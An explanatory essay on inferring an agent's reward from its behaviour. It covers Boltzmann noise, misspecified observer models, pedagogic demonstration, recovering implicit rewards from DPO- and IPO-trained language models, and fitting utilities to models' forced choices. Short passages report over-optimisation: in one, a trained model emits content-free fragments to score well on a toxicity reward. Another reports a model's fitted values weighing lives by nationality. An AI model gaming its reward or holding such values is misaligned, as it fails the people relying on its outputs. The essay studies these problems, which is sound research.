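Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars in the right lane while keeping up her speed. The observer has to infer the weight she gives to speed, which can be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. If all four weights are equally likely, the observer has log 4, or 1.386, nats to learn. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knows which.

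| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (nats) | Grouping of the four weights that would give about this much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | two and two (0.693) |
| 5 | 0.562 | three and one (0.562) |
| 7 | 0.004 | all four together (0) |

With seven steps, the driver merges in much the same way whatever her weight on speed. With three or five, she merges if the weight is low, but if it is high enough she swerves off the road to overtake the car in front. The last column gives the information gained by learning only which of two groups her weight belongs to. The close match suggests that the observer learned whether she swerved and almost nothing else, so he still couldn't tell apart two weights that produced the same manoeuvre.

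The figure of 0.004 depends partly on a modelling choice. The simulated driver was deterministic, so Chan and colleagues had to invent some noise to apply Bayes' theorem, and this noise hid small differences between her merges. An observer with a perfect recording and an exact model of her planning could use those differences. However, a second method, which fitted weights directly to her path, also did badly when she planned seven steps ahead. The cosine similarity between its estimate and the true weights (where 1 is perfect) was 0.999 when she planned three steps ahead but only 0.350 at seven, even though the search started from the true weights. Chan and colleagues tried this method on only one set of weights.

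### From no information to all of it

Two theorems by Chan and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In the first, one action always earns a reward of θ and every other action earns nothing. Since θ is positive, a perfect planner always takes the rewarded action, and its behaviour contains no information about θ. A deterministic agent could instead follow a different policy for each value of θ. With three states and two actions there are eight possible policies, so its behaviour can distinguish eight values, or 3 bits. An observer who knows which policy goes with which value needs to see only one action in each state to identify θ.

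Chan and colleagues call this agent contrived, and most of its policies are bad ways to earn reward. But it shows that a deterministic agent can reveal how large its reward is, as long as its policy changes with the reward.

The other theorem uses a standard Boltzmann agent choosing between two actions in a single state. The actions are worth θ and 0, where θ is a whole number from 1 to some maximum. A perfect planner again always takes the better action. The Boltzmann agent takes it with a probability that is different for every θ, so the exact probability identifies θ, however many values are possible.

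This is the problem of the two tea drinkers again, and the theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact probability. Suppose β = 1 and θ can be any whole number from 1 to 64. The exact probability provides all 6 bits of information about θ, but observing a thousand choices provides only about 0.7 bits on average, because in 89% of cases the agent never takes the worse action in any of the thousand.

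A finite record reveals even less about θ when θ has more possible values. If θ could be any whole number up to a million, the observer would learn almost nothing from a thousand choices, since nearly all the possible values would produce an unbroken run of the same choice. So the claim that Boltzmann agents can be arbitrarily more informative holds only for an observer who knows their choice probabilities.

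The weaker claim that noise can help still holds. A Boltzmann agent's choices always give some information about θ, whereas a perfect planner's give none, however long the record. A noisier Boltzmann agent may reveal much more. At β = 0.05, a thousand choices provide about 3 of the 6 bits. In the random environments, Boltzmann noise beat perfect planning even with recordings of at most 30 steps. The benefit depends on β being low enough that the observer sees the agent make mistakes.

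Changing the environment can make even a perfect planner's choices informative, as in the earlier example with three actions. In another proof, Chan and colleagues construct altered environments numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In environment i, the agent's usual action earns nothing, and the alternative is worth taking only if θ is at least i. Observing one choice in each of six well-chosen environments would identify θ among 64 values.

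### When the observer has the wrong model

These advantages require a correct model of the agent's errors. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that every agent was a Boltzmann agent with β = 10. His log loss could be higher than if he had ignored the behaviour. For example, an agent that plans no more than four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because it can't foresee the large one. The observer concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more. As such evidence lowers the probability he gives the true reward, his log loss rises. If that probability falls to 0.1%, his log loss is 6.9 nats, compared with 4.16 under his initial beliefs.

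An observer who knew the type of error but not its size often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Treating a short horizon as excessive discounting, or the reverse, also worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise. These comparisons used only simulated agents, whose errors each came from a single known change to the equation.

Even if the Boltzmann rule is correct, the observer can assume the wrong β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) simulated people who gave five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in a grid world, and an observer who considered 1,000 possible rewards. Overestimating β harmed the observer's inference much more than underestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that a slight underestimate seems safer, although the effect depends on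 the amount of data.

Assuming too high a β is dangerous because the observer then treats mistakes as strong evidence of what the agent prefers. Suppose an agent with β = 1 values tea one unit more than coffee, and the observer is deciding between this preference and its opposite. Each time the agent chooses coffee, the observer multiplies the odds that it prefers coffee by exp(assumed β). This factor is 2.7 if he assumes the correct β, but about 22,000 if he assumes 10. In about 12% of records of five choices, the agent chooses coffee more often than tea, and an observer who assumes 10 is then almost certain that it prefers coffee. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

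They also offer a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward fits her choices best, whatever β the observer assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. The result fails when the possible rewards differ in strength, because an unbroken run of the same choice always favours the reward with the larger gap between the options. The observer still ranks the options correctly at any β above 0.

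This harm need not conflict with the result that a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. In the setting of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that result holds if the rescaled reward is among those the observer considers possible. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had a fixed list of rewards and only five pieces of feedback, so the list might not have included a suitably rescaled reward, and later choices might not have corrected an early mistake. The condition is hard to meet for a near-deterministic agent if the assumed β is moderate, because the rescaled reward becomes enormous. The framework doesn't cover fully deterministic agents.

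Fitting β can partly compensate for other kinds of error. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped with myopic and extremal agents but not with optimists. But a good fit to behaviour did not guarantee a good estimate of the reward. When γ was 0.1, the Boltzmann rule fitted the myopic agent's behaviour well, but about equally well for every reward tried, so the observer could not pick the right one.

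*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is an agent that differs from the observer's model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose true reward is very far from the one he infers. This worst case is unlikely to arise naturally, because the construction changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see.

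Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average error in the model. The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the reward changes. For two options and a Boltzmann agent, this curvature is β²p(1−p), which is also the Fisher information about the gap. The bound is therefore weakest for near-deterministic agents. With β = 1, 2/c is at least 8 if every possible reward puts p near one half, but at least 2,000 if any of them makes p = 0.999.

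The observer can also be wrong about the agent's circumstances. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shelf holds nothing else, an observer who thinks the shelf was full will conclude that she is very fond of peanuts. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes, the observer's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Missing information can also mislead the observer. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor's near-optimal decision can look like a mistake if the medical record omits something she saw. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her decisions look optimal.

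### Can behaviour reveal the errors too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't know how an agent errs can't separate its errors from its values using behaviour alone. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy a planner. Their observer knows the agent's deterministic policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

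Many pairs do. Someone who always takes tea may like it and choose the best drink. She may instead hate it and choose the worst drink every time, or want nothing at all and take tea out of habit. The same explanations exist for any policy:

- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward;
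- a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

If a planner p and a reward R fit the policy, so do the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help the observer choose between these two explanations, because both predict the same behaviour in every environment. It did help when the observer knew that the agent was optimal.

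The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that presses one button until someone flips a switch, then presses another. The switch might override the machine's preference for the first button, let it act on a preference it always had for the second, or change which button it prefers. We know the machine's complete algorithm, but that doesn't settle which description is right.

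Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short program can compute the policy from any planner and reward that fit it, and another can build each of the three artificial explanations listed above from the policy. None of the three is therefore much longer than the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the three artificial ones because it must also specify every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate.

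This conjecture is the most disputable step. A sensible explanation may be long, but the shortest program that reproduces a person's complicated behaviour might also have to include her wants and biases. The artificial explanations have to be built from the policy, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Even so, this would help the observer little, because a difference of a few bits is weak evidence and the explanation with both signs reversed would still be almost as simple.

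Another objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. One could say that the universe's laws do nothing and its initial conditions contain all of history, yet physicists still find useful laws. But physicists can choose an experiment's initial conditions and see what follows, whereas an observer of human behaviour can't normally choose what a person wants.

Ghosal and colleagues come close to doing so. They asked seven people to pursue five assigned reward functions, and estimated β for each reward from behaviour under the other four. The researchers made the task difficult with slippery controls, and an observer learned better from the demonstrations when it used the estimated β. The same method should distinguish someone who pursues her reward from someone who works against it. But it assumes that people adopt the goals they are given and plan the same way when they pursue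 their own.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and don't think finding them is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. The observer in Chan and colleagues' simulations didn't need any because it was given the agent's planner. Their results therefore show how much behaviour can reveal about values when the observer already knows how the agent plans.

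### Demonstrating in order to teach

None of these agents was trying to inform anyone, but a demonstrator who knows that someone is watching can plan well and still choose actions that make her reward clear.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher in three steps. They start with an agent who simply does the task and follows the Boltzmann rule. An observer uses Bayes' theorem to infer this agent's reward R from its path j. The teacher then chooses a path with probability proportional to

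P(observer infers R | j)^α,

where a larger α means that she chooses the most informative path more consistently.

A robot starts in the bottom middle cell of a grid three cells wide and two high, and its goal is either the top left or the top right corner. It can reach either corner by going sideways and then up, or up and then sideways. A robot that is indifferent between these routes goes up first half the time, so its first move gives an observer 0.5 bits about the goal on average. A robot trying to teach the observer its goal always goes sideways first, which reveals the goal at once and gives the full bit. Its behavior is completely deterministic, and its route is just as short.

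Ho and colleagues found that people do something similar. In one experiment, they told some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where it was. The second group took the more revealing route on 1.82 of every three relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group. In another experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants who were teaching visited more colours of safe tile than those just doing the task, and sometimes walked back and forth over them. The teachers revisited cells 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, yet earned about as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method also recovered the reward function more accurately from the teachers' paths.

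The teachers in this experiment conveyed which colours were dangerous, but the penalty for a dangerous tile was always 2 points. To show how bad a tile is, a teacher would need a trade-off. For example, if each step lost the teacher a point, taking five extra steps to avoid a tile would show that the penalty for crossing it is at least 5 points.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when an observer doesn't know whether a demonstrator is teaching, it is safer to assume that she isn't. They compare a literal robot, which assumes that the person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching. A literal robot facing a teacher always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot facing someone who isn't teaching. The proof assumes only that each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that a literal robot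 does no worse with a teacher than with someone who is just doing the task.

When Milli and Dragan reanalysed the coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot did slightly better even with participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. In simulations with this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal one.

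Milli and Dragan also show that a model that predicts demonstrations better can be worse for inferring rewards. It may be more accurate on actions that already identify the reward but wrong about the ambiguous ones. An observer who picks a model of the agent by how well it predicts behaviour may therefore pick the wrong one for learning the agent's values.

A robot can request specific demonstrations instead of guessing whether someone is teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot requests further demonstrations about the task features it is unsure of. It assumes a high β for those features and a low β for the rest, because the demonstrator was told which features to attend to.

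People can also learn to give better demonstrations. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports simulations in which every demonstration completed the task, but variations in path, contact angle or timing reduced the robot's later success by 70 percentage points on average. In a study of 20 novices, robots taught by trained demonstrators succeeded at moving blocks 63 percentage points more often than those taught by untrained ones, and some advantage remained on new tasks two months later. The robots learned policies, so the study measures how well people taught behaviour, not whether an observer could infer the demonstrators' rewards more accurately.

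## Recovering the reward a language model was trained on

An observer who infers a person's reward can seldom check it against the true one. This check is possible with some language models because their developers chose the reward. If training reached its optimum, a short formula connects that reward to the probabilities of the model's answers, so the observer can calculate the reward from those probabilities. With only a sample of answers, the observer may see the same one every time and learn little about how much higher its reward was than that of other answers.

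### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a reference model that can already answer questions. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

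P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1, and people who train language models know it as the Bradley–Terry model.

The next step is to train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Let π(y) and π_ref(y) be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give answer y to a particular prompt. Training maximises

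Σ π(y) × r(y) − λ × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Without this penalty, the model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model had scored that answer highly by mistake.

To find the best policy, define

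π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + λ × log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ × log Z − λ × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π*(y)).

The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. This policy is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, except that each answer's weight is also multiplied by its reference probability.

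Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when we compare two of them:

r(A) − r(B) = λ × [log(π(A) / π(B)) − log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))].

The reward gap is therefore λ times the change in log-odds from the reference model to the trained one. Researchers call a reward computed this way the model's implicit reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities, just as potential shaping didn't change the robot's behaviour, so the observer can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts.

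### A thousand answers or two probabilities

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, λ is 0.1, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The trained model's log-odds of giving A are 1/0.1 = 10, so it gives A with probability 0.99995.

An observer who samples a thousand answers has a 96% chance of seeing only A. If he does, he can conclude with 95% confidence that the log-odds are at least 5.8 and the reward gap at least 0.58, but he can't put an upper limit on either. If he can read the exact probabilities, he can calculate the gap without sampling. The logarithm of their ratio is 10, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives a reward gap of 1. Anyone who has both models' weights can compute these probabilities by multiplying together the probabilities of an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the ones before it.

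The people whose comparisons produced the reward may have been far less consistent than the language model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means they prefer A only 73% of the time. The language model almost always gives A because its β is 10 and theirs is 1.

The reference model matters as much as the trained one. The table applies the formula with λ = 0.1 to four pairs of probabilities.

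| Reference probability of A | Trained probability of A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 1.0 |
| 99.995% | 99.995% | 0 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 60% | −0.2 |

In the second row, the model almost always gives A although training never rewarded A more than B. In the last two rows, the trained model more often gives the answer with the lower reward. An observer who sees only the trained model can therefore get even the order of the rewards wrong. This could not happen if the agent simply followed the Boltzmann rule and the observer knew its choice probabilities.

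### When one answer always wins

A similar problem arises earlier in the process if the people comparing answers are too consistent. If they always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite reward gap between A and B, as in any logistic model with complete separation. The gap remains infinite when divided by the penalty weight λ, so the optimal policy never gives B, however large λ is.

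This problem matters even if people are rarely unanimous, because developers usually collect only one judgement of each pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that it is then tempting to treat that judgement as a preference that holds 100% of the time. A pair on which people would split 73 to 27 looks as one-sided as one on which they would all agree.

The danger is greatest in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the winning answers become as likely as possible to win. For each pair, it minimises

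log(1 + exp(−λh)),

where h is the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference model. This loss keeps falling as h grows.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that when no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set each answer's probability separately, every optimal solution has an infinite h for every pair, for any λ above zero. The penalty can slow training, but it can't change the solution training ends at.

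DPO requires only that the winning answers be much more likely than the losing ones, so nearly all the probability can go to answers that nobody compared. Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that ignores word order. In that model, training can make the winning answer less likely and favour a string that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

If an observer applied the formula to a model trained this way, he would find very large reward gaps. Their size would depend largely on when the developers stopped training, and would be a poor measure of how much better people thought the winning answers were.

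### Keeping the gap finite

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy. It considers a family of training objectives that apply an increasing function Ψ to the probability that an answer beats a rival, average the results, and subtract the usual penalty. Standard training and DPO are the special case in which Ψ gives the log-odds. Raising the probability of winning from 99% to 99.9% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and winning with certainty has infinite value.

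Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself, so going from 99% to certainty adds only 0.01. In practice, IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2λ))²

for each pair, with h defined as before. At λ = 0.1 the target for h is 5, which takes a model from 50% to 99.3% and no further. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes a small synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

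IPO keeps the gap finite but doesn't measure how large it should be. If people prefer A to B with frequency p, the average loss for this pair is smallest when h = (p − ½)/λ, so the formula for the implicit reward gives a gap of p − ½. When everyone prefers A, the gap is ½, whether B contains a spelling error or dangerous medical advice.

The loss also doesn't limit how far the probability of either answer moves from the reference model, only the ratio between the two, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. If the reference model gives each of two answers 40% of the time, a trained model that gives them 14.8% and 0.1% of the time meets the target of 5, even though it now gives some other answer 85% of the time.

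Fisch and colleagues prefer to bring back the separate reward model, using a method called reward distillation. Developers fit a reward model, then train the language model until its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's gaps. Fisch and colleagues prove that this gives the optimal policy if the training pairs cover all possible answers. Apart from the scale of λ, IPO is the special case in which every winner has a reward of 1 and every loser has a reward of 0.

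A test of distillation on summaries used 30,000 comparisons, selected so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data, and versions of it did better when the data were biased. Some of these versions considered several plausible reward models and favoured policies close to the reference model. But the reward model learns from the same one-sided comparisons, so the limits that developers place on it determine how large a reward gap it assigns to a pair when the preference is unanimous. Similarly, if someone chose tea over coffee a thousand times out of a thousand, a statistician's estimate of the strength of that preference would depend on how many imaginary coffee choices the statistician added to the record.

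By 2026, developers could choose among many such methods, and theorists were still working out what they guarantee. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to training with constraints and bounds its error for a limited amount of data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) write that methods whose loss is lowest at a finite gap, such as IPO, sometimes help in practice, but that none provably prevents over-optimisation. Over-optimisation occurs when a model's answers get worse while its training loss improves.

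Their own method trains several copies of a model on separate parts of the data and gives an answer a high probability only if all the copies do. The resulting models beat the two starting models in 76% and 87% of comparisons, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two rival methods. This caution makes the method less useful for measuring rewards, because it underestimates uncertain gaps between them by design.

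The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to exp(R)/ε², where R is the range of possible rewards and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Increasing R from 5 to 10 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by about 150. This is because, as with the tea drinkers, exceptions become rarer as the gap between the options grows.

Barla and colleagues report a conjecture that no method can avoid this exponential growth with a fixed set of comparisons. Collecting new comparisons during training, as in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), can confine the growth to a less important part of the bound. One would expect this if new comparisons can pair answers of similar quality, as an observer does when looking for an agent's indifference point.

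### Inferring the reward from answers alone

An observer who can't read any probabilities can still compare answers from the two models. Suppose he receives one answer from each, y₁ and y₂, in random order. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that y₁ is the one from the trained model are

π(y₁) × π_ref(y₂) / (π(y₂) × π_ref(y₁)) = exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / λ).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so an observer can estimate the reward divided by λ by treating the trained model's answer as the winner of each pair. The method fails if the two models' answers hardly overlap. In the example with a reward gap of 1, the observer would need about 44,000 pairs to see one in which the trained model gave B and the reference model gave A.

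A group at Imperial College London has used pairs of this kind in three studies of models trained to avoid toxic text. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the researchers could check the reward they recovered against the real one.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began with a toy task in which a model completed sentences with a toxic or harmless adjective. They looked for a reward that scored the trained model's harmless completions well above the original model's toxic ones. The recovered reward identified 90% of the examples it should have, but its ranking agreed only moderately with the true reward's ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.40 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

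They then studied models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. However, their description suggests that they fitted these rewards to human-written comments already labelled toxic or harmless, which they used as stand-ins for the outputs of a perfectly trained model. If so, the accuracy mainly shows that one can learn a toxicity classifier from labelled comments.

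Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the 60 classified about equally well but assigned rewards of quite different sizes. They regard this variety as a strength, since a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But it also means that an observer can't tell from the data how strongly training discouraged toxicity.

They also used the recovered rewards to train fresh models. For the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original reward had barely changed its behaviour.

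*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single recovered reward with a probability distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a bell-shaped prior for the weight of each text feature and updates it with pairs of answers from models before and after training. The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On the toxicity task, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer higher in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the largest. On a second task, which rewarded helpfulness, it did so in about 73%.

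Even the true reward would not have reached 100%. On a set of high-risk prompts, only 12 to 26% of the untrained models' continuations were toxic, so the two answers in many pairs probably differed little in toxicity.

Fitting the data over five rounds produced a far narrower distribution than fitting it in a single round, with about the same accuracy (75% and 76%). Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as reduced ambiguity. But with exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the final distribution, so some of the narrowing may come from their approximation. A narrow distribution also doesn't establish the scale of the reward, because the observer fixes the equivalent of 1/λ in advance.

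In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranked incorrectly or scored nearly equally. They measured the distance between the inferred and known rewards after removing differences in scale and zero point. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the exact opposite, while two unrelated sets of bell-shaped scores would be about 1.4 apart. The table gives their results for a 410-million-parameter model, along with the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy for which 1 is perfect.

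| Method | F1 score | Distance from known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Extra weight, errors found with toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Extra weight, errors found with toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Extra weight, errors found without labels, maximum margin | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Extra weight, errors found without labels, maximum entropy | 0.80 | 0.82 |

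Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the known reward, but their figures show the opposite. The two best classifiers were the furthest from it. A reward can separate toxic text from harmless text and still get the differences within each group badly wrong.

When they trained a model on the inferred rewards, about 6% of its output was toxic with the new method and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% when they used the true reward. Training a model is a more demanding test of a reward than classification, because it pushes the model towards answers that the reward overrates. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, training on the reward inferred in the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words only because they have almost no content. Rewards from later rounds did not have this effect.

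### What the formula needs

Even with exact probabilities, the observer needs the reference model. Companies often train a model in several stages, each with its own starting point, and release only the final version. The reference probabilities must also be accurate for rare answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) warn in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the implicit reward is undefined if the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated if it is small. At λ = 0.1, a tenfold error in one reference probability changes the inferred gap by 0.23.

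He also needs λ because, like β, it can't be separated from the scale of the rewards. Without λ, he can still recover the ratio of two reward gaps if λ was the same for both.

The requirement that training reached its optimum is the hardest to check. Suppose the developers in the example with a reward gap of 1 had stopped training when the log-odds reached 5 instead of 10. The formula would return a gap of 0.5, and no one could detect the mistake from the probabilities. If training had progressed further on some prompts than on others, the ratios would be wrong too. The formula gives an implicit reward for any two models that assign every answer some probability, even if the second was never trained on a reward.

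An observer who works from samples must also know how the developer drew them. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability. If A and B in the example are single tokens, such a system would never output B, and no number of samples would reveal the gap.

### Is the training reward the model's own preference?

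Bou and colleagues describe their method as a way to verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve". Functionalists, who judge preferences by how well they explain behaviour, have some reason to agree. A model trained to the optimum chooses exactly as an agent would if it valued the reward and disliked departing from the reference model. The reward therefore explains every change training made, including changes to the probabilities of answers the model almost never gives.

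But the reward accounts only for the changes made by later training. Suppose a model learned from human writing to give A almost always, and its later training treated A and B alike. Its reward gap is zero, but it would be odd to conclude that the model is indifferent between A and B. Adding λ × log π_ref(y) would make the reward cover earlier learning too. The total is then λ × log π(y) plus a constant, the same log-of-the-policy reward that fitted the robot in the kitchen. A reward of this kind fits any policy that gives every answer some probability, so it would fit a mere habit just as well.

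A model may also have learned something other than what its developers rewarded. For example, avoiding swear words could earn most of the reward for avoiding toxicity. Bou and colleagues' results show how easily two such rewards can be confused. Their first-round reward came from the answers of a model that wrote coherent text, but a model trained on that reward wrote fragments, so the reward described the original model's preferences poorly.

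Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a reward recovered from toxicity data may miss the model's broader preferences. Bou and colleagues infer a distribution over rewards, which an observer can at least use to tell when he is extrapolating. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread of the inferred reward distinguished the altered cases from normal ones much better than a toxicity score did.

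It seems reasonable to treat the training reward as a hypothesis about what the model prefers, and to test it where rival hypotheses predict different choices. For example, to test whether a model avoids toxicity or just swear words, we can compare a politely worded threat, which is toxic but contains no swear words, with a friendly message full of them, which may be harmless. If the reference model would have written either, but the trained model avoids the threat and writes the friendly message, that supports the toxicity reward over a simple aversion to swear words.

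## Utilities fitted to a language model's forced choices

An observer can ask a language model which of two things it would prefer without knowing how developers trained it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth, and fitted a utility to each. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, that coherence increases with capability, and that some of the values are disturbing. For example, they reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

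There is good evidence that these models rank outcomes fairly consistently. The figure of ten lives is much less certain because it depends on how far apart the fitted utilities are, which is hard to estimate when the models gave the same answer to many questions nearly every time.

### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes to a model, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and sampled ten answers per order. If the model picked one outcome in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for that outcome.

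They then fit a version of Thurstone's model. Every outcome has its own mean utility μ and variance σ², and different outcomes fluctuate independently. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. An 80% preference therefore puts the two means 0.84 combined standard deviations apart.

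Mazeika and colleagues estimated a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes by asking about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Each outcome appeared in roughly 36 pairs. They began with random pairs in which every outcome appeared twice. After fitting the model to the answers, they added up to 500 pairs at a time and fitted it again. They preferred pairs whose two means were among the closest 10% and whose outcomes had appeared least often. Like bisection, this procedure concentrates on pairs near indifference, where the observer learns most from each answer.

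Across 23 models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, answered the same question more consistently. Average confidence, which is the share of a pair's 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome, averaged over all pairs, had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU score. More capable models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, a cycle that no utility function can represent. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed such a cycle.

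The utilities were also robust to many superficial changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question or relabelled the options. Placing the questions after long software engineering tasks also made little difference.

### Better fit or firmer answers

In the first version of their work, Mazeika and colleagues measured how well the utilities described a model by cross-entropy loss. If the model chooses x over y with frequency p and the utilities predict q, the loss on that pair is

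−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This is the entropy of the model's choice plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. A perfect prediction makes the divergence zero, but the entropy remains.

| How the model's answers split | Loss of a perfect prediction (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 |
| 80/20 | 0.50 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 |
| 99/1 | 0.06 |

The loss therefore falls as a model becomes more decisive, even if its ordering is no more coherent. Suppose two language models rank all outcomes identically and follow Thurstone's model exactly, but the second has a third as much noise. If the first picks one outcome over another 80% of the time, the second picks it 99.4% of the time, and the lowest possible loss on that pair drops from 0.50 to 0.04.

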